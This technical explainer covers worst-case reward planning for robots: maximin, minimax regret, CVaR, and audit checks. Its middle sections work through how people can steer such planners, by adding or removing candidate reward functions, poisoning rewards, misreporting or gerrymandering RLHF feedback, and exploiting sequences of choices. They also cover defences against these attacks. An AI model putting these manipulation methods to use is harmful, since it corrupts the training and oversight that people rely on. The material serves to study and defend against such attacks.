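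In that study the robot knew for certain which feature people had neglected, but outside an experiment it has to guess. The method also uses a language model to classify features as irrelevant, and concentrates their weights near zero. This step is risky for a cautious planner. If the language model wrongly classified lava as irrelevant, the posterior would contain few reward functions that penalize lava, and worst-case planning and further questions would probably not expose the mistake.

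### When to stop asking

A planner can combine these results in a simple loop:

1. **Compute the minimax-regret policy and its largest regret, δ.** Use the environment in which the robot will act and the options it really has.
2. **Inspect the witness reward.** If it is absurd, for example because it rates identical squares of unknown ground very differently, the reward set is too loose. Adding the missing constraint may save dozens of questions, since one answer then covers all the squares.
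3. **Ask about the states that produce the regret.** These are the states with uncertain rewards that the chosen policy and the best policy for the witness reward visit at different rates. Among the possible questions, prefer one whose least helpful answer still reduces δ substantially.
4. **Update the reward set, with a margin for error, and repeat.**
5. **Act when the remaining regret is worth less than another question.**

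The last step requires a penalty c for each question, in the same unit as the reward and including whatever the robot loses while it waits. If δ is below c, the planner should act without asking, because even a complete answer can't save more than δ. If δ is above c, a question is clearly worthwhile when every possible answer would reduce the minimax regret by more than c. A planner that looks only one question ahead can stop asking too early. For example, if the shortcut is safe only when two unknown facts agree, learning either fact alone may leave the regret unchanged, while learning both settles the choice.

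The comparison should count every time the robot will use the answer. For a single trip, the three-route robot should give up at most 6.86 units of reward to learn about the patch. If it will make the same trip 100 times and can't find out the patch's value by crossing it, the answer is worth up to 686.

If δ stays high and nobody can answer questions, Lazzati and Metelli say the designer must either accept a weaker guarantee or make stronger assumptions about how the existing evidence relates to the true reward. Stronger assumptions shrink the reward set and reduce δ, but the smaller δ is not a guarantee if those assumptions are wrong.

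## How each rule can be exploited

People usually supply the answers, proxies and trained reward models behind a reward set, and some of these people may want the robot to behave in a particular way. Under a worst-case rule, a single candidate reward function can determine the policy, no matter how little evidence supports it.

### Adding one candidate

Suppose somebody who wants the robot to take Shortcut adds a candidate D to the three-route table. (This D is unrelated to the one in the section on unfamiliar states.)

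| Route | A | B | C | D (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | −100 |
| Shortcut | −10 | 5 | 18 | 0 |

The attacker's −100 is now Detour's worst score, while Shortcut's is −10, so a maximin planner that must pick one route switches from Detour to Shortcut. If it can randomise, it takes Shortcut with probability 0.91. Under minimax regret, the probability p of taking Shortcut rises from 0.57 to 0.89, the solution of 12p = 100(1 − p). If the attacker had used −1,000 instead, both probabilities would be 0.99.

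Maximin depends on how low the scores are, while minimax regret depends on the differences between them. Adding 110 to all of D's scores leaves D's preferences unchanged but raises its lowest score to 10, so the maximin planner goes back to Detour. The minimax-regret planner still takes Shortcut with probability 0.89. An attacker can therefore steer a minimax-regret planner by reporting large differences between the routes' scores, but has to give the other routes very low scores to steer a maximin planner.

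A planner that maximises expected value weights each claim by its probability. This limits an attacker's influence, but a large enough claim can still change the plan. Suppose an attacker wants the robot to avoid the patch and adds a candidate that scores Shortcut at −100 and the other routes at 0. The planner switches to Detour once that candidate's probability exceeds 2.3%. CVaR magnifies small probabilities. With 33 samples each of A, B and C and one of D, D makes up a fifth of a 5% tail, so a CVaR planner using that tail takes Shortcut with probability 0.91, as the maximin planner does. With a 20% tail, it stays with Detour.

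D is also implausible, because Detour crosses only familiar ground. If the designer requires every candidate to score Detour at 2, an attacker can change only the value of Shortcut. As long as A remains in the set, no added candidate can then make the maximin planner cross the patch, because any chance of crossing lowers the value under A below 2. The attacker can still keep a maximin planner off any unfamiliar ground by adding one candidate that scores that ground as harmful. The attacker can also still push the minimax-regret planner toward the patch or away from it. For example, adding a candidate that scores Shortcut at 202 raises that planner's probability of crossing to 0.94.

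Removing a candidate can be just as effective. In the original table, if someone falsely answers that Shortcut is at least as good as Detour, that single answer eliminates A, and both worst-case planners then take Shortcut every time.

### Rescaling as a defence

A designer can limit inflated claims with the rescaling from the section on minimax regret. Here, the rescaling gives each candidate reward function a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1 over the original three routes.

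| Route | A | B | C | D (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.83 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 1 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best score is now 1 under every candidate, so maximin and minimax regret select the same policy. Adding D raises the probability of Shortcut only from 0.47 to 0.50. No candidate that ranks Shortcut first can raise it above 0.50, because an even split between Detour and Shortcut has a regret of at most 0.5 under any such candidate, and taking Shortcut more often would increase the regret under A.

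Rescaling also removes real differences in stakes. If D is accurate and Detour really does carry a penalty of 100, the robot's expected regret under D is 50 with rescaling and 10.7 without it.

An attacker can also change the range by proposing a new route, without adding any candidate. Suppose the attacker proposes a fourth route that scores −1,000 under A and 0 under B and C. If the designer uses it to set the range, Detour's advantage over Shortcut under A shrinks from 1 to 0.012, and the robot takes Shortcut with probability 0.99. The designer should therefore fix the routes that set the range before anyone else can propose routes.

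A less drastic defence is to cap the difference between each candidate's best and worst routes. A cap of 20, just above C's difference of 18, leaves A, B and C unchanged, and D then raises the minimax-regret probability of Shortcut only from 0.57 to 0.63. But the designer needs an independent reason to believe that no real difference exceeds the cap.

### Planning against a poisoned reward

An attacker may also alter the reward function before the planner sees it. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) uses maximin as a defence. The attacker in this paper knows the true rewards and the dynamics, and chooses the smallest change to the rewards, in Euclidean distance, that makes a target policy better than every other deterministic policy by a margin of at least ε.

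Suppose A is the true reward, and an attacker wants the robot to take Shortcut, with a margin of 1.

| Route | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | −3 |
| Detour | 2 | −3 |
| Shortcut | −10 | −2 |

A robot that trusts the poisoned reward takes Shortcut and earns −10. The defence assumes that the attacker changed the rewards as little as possible. Such an attacker stops once the target leads by the margin ε, so an alternative that trails the target by exactly ε may originally have been much better. In the table, both Stay and Detour trail Shortcut by exactly 1, so moving any amount of reward from Shortcut back to Stay, Detour or both gives a possible true reward. Moving 3 to Stay and 5 to Detour recovers the actual one.

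For a general MDP, Banihashem and colleagues consider every policy that differs from the target in one action and scores exactly ε less. They prove that the possible true rewards are the poisoned reward plus any non-negative multiples of these policies' occupancy frequencies minus the target's. The multiples have no upper limit, so in the example any policy that takes Shortcut more often than Stay, or more often than Detour, can score arbitrarily badly. The maximin policy therefore has the highest score under the poisoned reward among policies that do neither, and a linear program finds it. In the example, it takes each route a third of the time and scores −2.67.

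The theorems guarantee that the defended policy's true score is never below its poisoned score, but give a weaker guarantee about how it compares with the best policy. In the example, the defence reduces the loss relative to Detour from 12 to 4.67, and the theorem for cases where actions don't affect the next state limits this loss to 6.17. When actions do affect later states, the defended policy can be less aligned than the attacker's target policy with one of the directions in which the true reward may differ. If so, it does worse than the target policy under some possible true rewards, and the gap can be arbitrarily large.

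The planner must also assume an upper limit on ε. If the attack happened, a limit that is too high does no harm, because the planner can infer the margin from the smallest gap in the poisoned rewards. A limit that is too low leaves only the poisoned reward in the set, so the robot does what the attacker wants. But if nobody attacked and the true rewards are −3, −3 and −2, a high limit makes the robot earn −2.67 instead of −2. An attacker who knows the limit can also make a change large enough to exceed it.

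In a 2021 test on a chain of four states, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 under the true reward, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. In two larger environments, the defence improved the score substantially whenever the assumed limit was high enough. Random noise added after the attack did more damage than noise added before it, because it hid the exact gaps that the defence relies on. An attacker could presumably hide them too by changing the rewards slightly more than necessary.

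### People who shape their feedback

The people whose answers train a reward model can also manipulate it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models k people who each compare pairs of outcomes. Each person's reward function is linear in known features, but they may answer as if they had a different one to get a policy they prefer. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by doing this, whatever the others report.

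One of the methods they examine, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the lowest utility across people, which is maximin with one candidate per person. They give an example with two people and two actions:

| Action | Person 1, honest | Person 1, reported | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

When both people answer honestly, the method selects a, which gives each of them 0.5. If person 1 pretends to get nothing from a, the method selects b, and person 1 actually gets 0.75. If the policy can randomise, the lie has less effect, but maximin still takes b 57% of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists minimax-regret approaches among the aggregation rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging, but the same lie still raises the probability that minimax regret takes b from 0.67 to 0.86.

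Averaging can produce worse failures. Suppose nine honest people each score one action 1 and another 0, on a scale that goes up to 10. A tenth person who barely prefers the second action can score it 10 and outweigh the other nine. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one dishonest person can make an existing averaging method produce a policy that is almost as bad as possible.

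They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total utility, where k is the number of people. They model training as an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship. A dictatorship selects the dictator's favourite, which may be worthless to everyone else even when the dictator's second choice is nearly as good for the dictator and best for all the others. With ten people, the favourite then provides about a tenth of the available utility. An extension of the theorem covers randomised methods.

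This limit applies to problems in general, but Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the policy can set the total of each feature independently. Their method estimates each person's feature weights, takes the median for each feature, and plans for the worst medians consistent with the estimation error. If three people weight the patch at −15, 0 and 13, the median is 0, and it stays at 0 even if the third person reports 13,000. This guards against noise in the answers without giving the most pessimistic person control. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves the possible gain.

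The support for this method is theoretical, and its assumption is hard to meet. A shortcut that crosses the patch also saves distance, so the robot can't choose the two features separately. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) describes medians as the popular way to keep several workers honest, and notes that many methods that adjust workers' weights over time assume honesty instead. Another option is to use payments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them, though Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

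Steering doesn't require anybody to lie. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studies an organiser who decides which people judge which items. The organiser sees only past judgments and can't change anyone's workload or the number of judges per item. If Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe, assigning health answers to Alice and political answers to Bob produces a stricter model, even though both judge honestly.

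They simulated this with recorded judgments of chatbot safety. In one design, the share of replies that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose by 63 percentage points compared with assignments that ignored past judgments. In three others it rose by 5 to 9 points, and one of those increases could have been due to chance. With ratings of hazards in road videos, the organiser could raise the average predicted score by 3.6 points or lower it by 3.5 on a 100-point scale. Setting part of the assignment by a rule that ignores judgments narrowed the gap between the two road models.

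### Sure losses through sequences of choices

An exploiter can leave the reward set alone and instead choose which options to offer, and in what order. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the standard argument. An agent thinks that the probability of rain tomorrow lies somewhere between 10% and 80%. It knows that it will get two offers in quick succession:

- The first bet loses 10 dollars if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't.
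- The second bet wins 15 dollars if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets gains 5 dollars whatever the weather. But the expected gain from the first bet alone could be as low as −5 dollars, and from the second alone as low as −7.5 dollars. A maximin agent that judges each bet separately therefore rejects both and gives up a guaranteed 5 dollars. Elga concluded that a perfectly rational agent always has exact probabilities.

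An agent avoids this problem if it remembers the first bet and counts it in its total. Once it has taken that bet, its worst case is −5 if it stops there and 5 if it also takes the second. Elga (2012) accepts in a correction, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that a maximin agent that looks ahead foresees this, takes both bets and escapes the argument.

An agent using minimax regret passes the same test without memory if it doesn't randomise. It takes a bet if the bet's lowest and highest expected gains add up to more than zero. The sums here are 7.5 and 2.5, so it takes both bets. In general, if two bets together always gain a positive amount c, their sums add up to 2c, so the sums can't both be negative. An agent that randomises separately on each bet takes the first with probability 0.71 and the second with probability 0.57, so it rejects both 12% of the time.

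As the section on maximin showed, memory doesn't protect the planner against chance events. In the terrain example, X scores 3 under r₁ and −1 under r₂, and Y the reverse. Suppose a gatekeeper charges 0.5 for a coin toss that decides which terrain the robot must cross. The toss has an expected score of 1 under either candidate, so the robot pays. Once the coin selects X, the robot faces a worst case of −1 and will pay another 0.5 to be released. Its inconsistent replanning has now lost it 1, whichever candidate is right, and the gatekeeper can offer the toss again. A minimax-regret robot that doesn't randomise crosses the terrain instead of paying to be released.

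A maximin robot that looks ahead avoids the loss, but it also gives up a guaranteed 0.5, because it foresees paying for release and so declines the toss. It would do better if it could avoid seeing the result of the toss until it had crossed. Elga notes in his correction that maximin agents will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2015) shows that the usual theorem in favour of free evidence doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs.

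Minimax regret has its own weakness because it depends on which options are available. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* describes a student who has an exam in two days and doesn't randomise. The table uses numbers that fit the paper's conditions.

| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Largest regret, day one | Largest regret, day two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 0 | 7 | 5 | No longer possible |
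| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Play both days | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

On day one, the student plans to play and then study. On day two, studying both days is no longer possible, so the student drops it from the comparison and plays again. Somebody can profit from this reversal by charging the student for each change of plan. If the default is to play on both days, the student will pay 0.1 on day one to switch to studying on day two, and another 0.1 on day two to switch back to playing. The student ends up playing on both days anyway and is 0.2 worse off than under the default, however hard the exam is.

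Keeping forgone options in the comparison fixes this. On day two, the student's regret is then still 4 for studying and 5 for playing, so the student studies. The paper proves that this prevents all such reversals if the agent learns nothing along the way. If the agent does learn something, keeping forgone options is still necessary but no longer enough. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, also separates new information from changing opportunities as sources of inconsistency. A planner that maximises expected value and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule avoids both kinds of inconsistency.

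Committing to the original plan protects an agent that uses either worst-case rule. The robot crosses whichever terrain the coin selects, and the student studies on day two. Elga objects that an agent who cares only about money has no reason to keep a plan, because the second bet's possible payoffs are the same whether or not the agent turned down the first. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions are too strong. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that handles the two bets, and then a sequence that is harder to escape.

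Elga's objection matters less for a robot, because the designer chooses the program before the first offer and can make it follow its plan. However, the forum post *Subagent perfect minimax* points out that even a committed plan can behave badly after a lucky start without weakening its guarantee, because the worst case may lie in a different course of events. The post proposes a refinement that also requires good behaviour after such a start.

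### Checks for an auditor

An auditor can measure how much a policy depends on any one input by changing that input and solving the problem again. The table shows the probability of Shortcut for the robot with all four candidates, using the original scores. The added route scores 12 under A, −20 under B and C, and −200 under D, and neither planner ever takes it.

| Change | Maximin | Minimax regret |
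|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B or C | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Remove D | 0 | 0.57 |
| Add 110 to D's scores | 0 | 0.89 |
| Divide D's scores by 10 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Add the irrelevant route | 0.91 | 0.80 |

**An auditor can remove each candidate in turn** to see which ones affect the choice of plan. Here only A and D do. The check can't show which of the influential candidates is false, so the auditor has to find out where each came from and what evidence supports it. An attacker can also defeat the check by adding D twice, since removing either copy then changes nothing. Removing everything that came from one person, dataset or reward model at once is therefore safer, but it still won't reveal an error that all the sources share.

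If adding a constant to one candidate reward function changes the maximin policy, someone should be able to justify that function's zero point. If dividing its scores by 10 changes either the maximin or the minimax-regret policy, someone should be able to justify its unit.

An auditor can add and remove routes that the robot would never take. If the minimax-regret policy changes, it depends on the list of options, so the auditor should check who wrote that list. The same test applies to any routes used for rescaling.

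When the candidate reward functions come from people's feedback, an auditor should check who judged which items, as well as how many judgments there were. Where enough recorded judgments exist, the auditor can reassign people to items at random, retrain on the judgments that match the new assignments, and see whether the original model is an outlier among the retrained ones.

A test for exploitability runs the planner through a sequence of offers, including offers to undo earlier choices for a small fee, and adds up the results under each candidate reward function. If some plan available at the start would have done better under all of them, the planner needs to remember its earlier choices, keep forgone options in the comparison, or commit to its plan.
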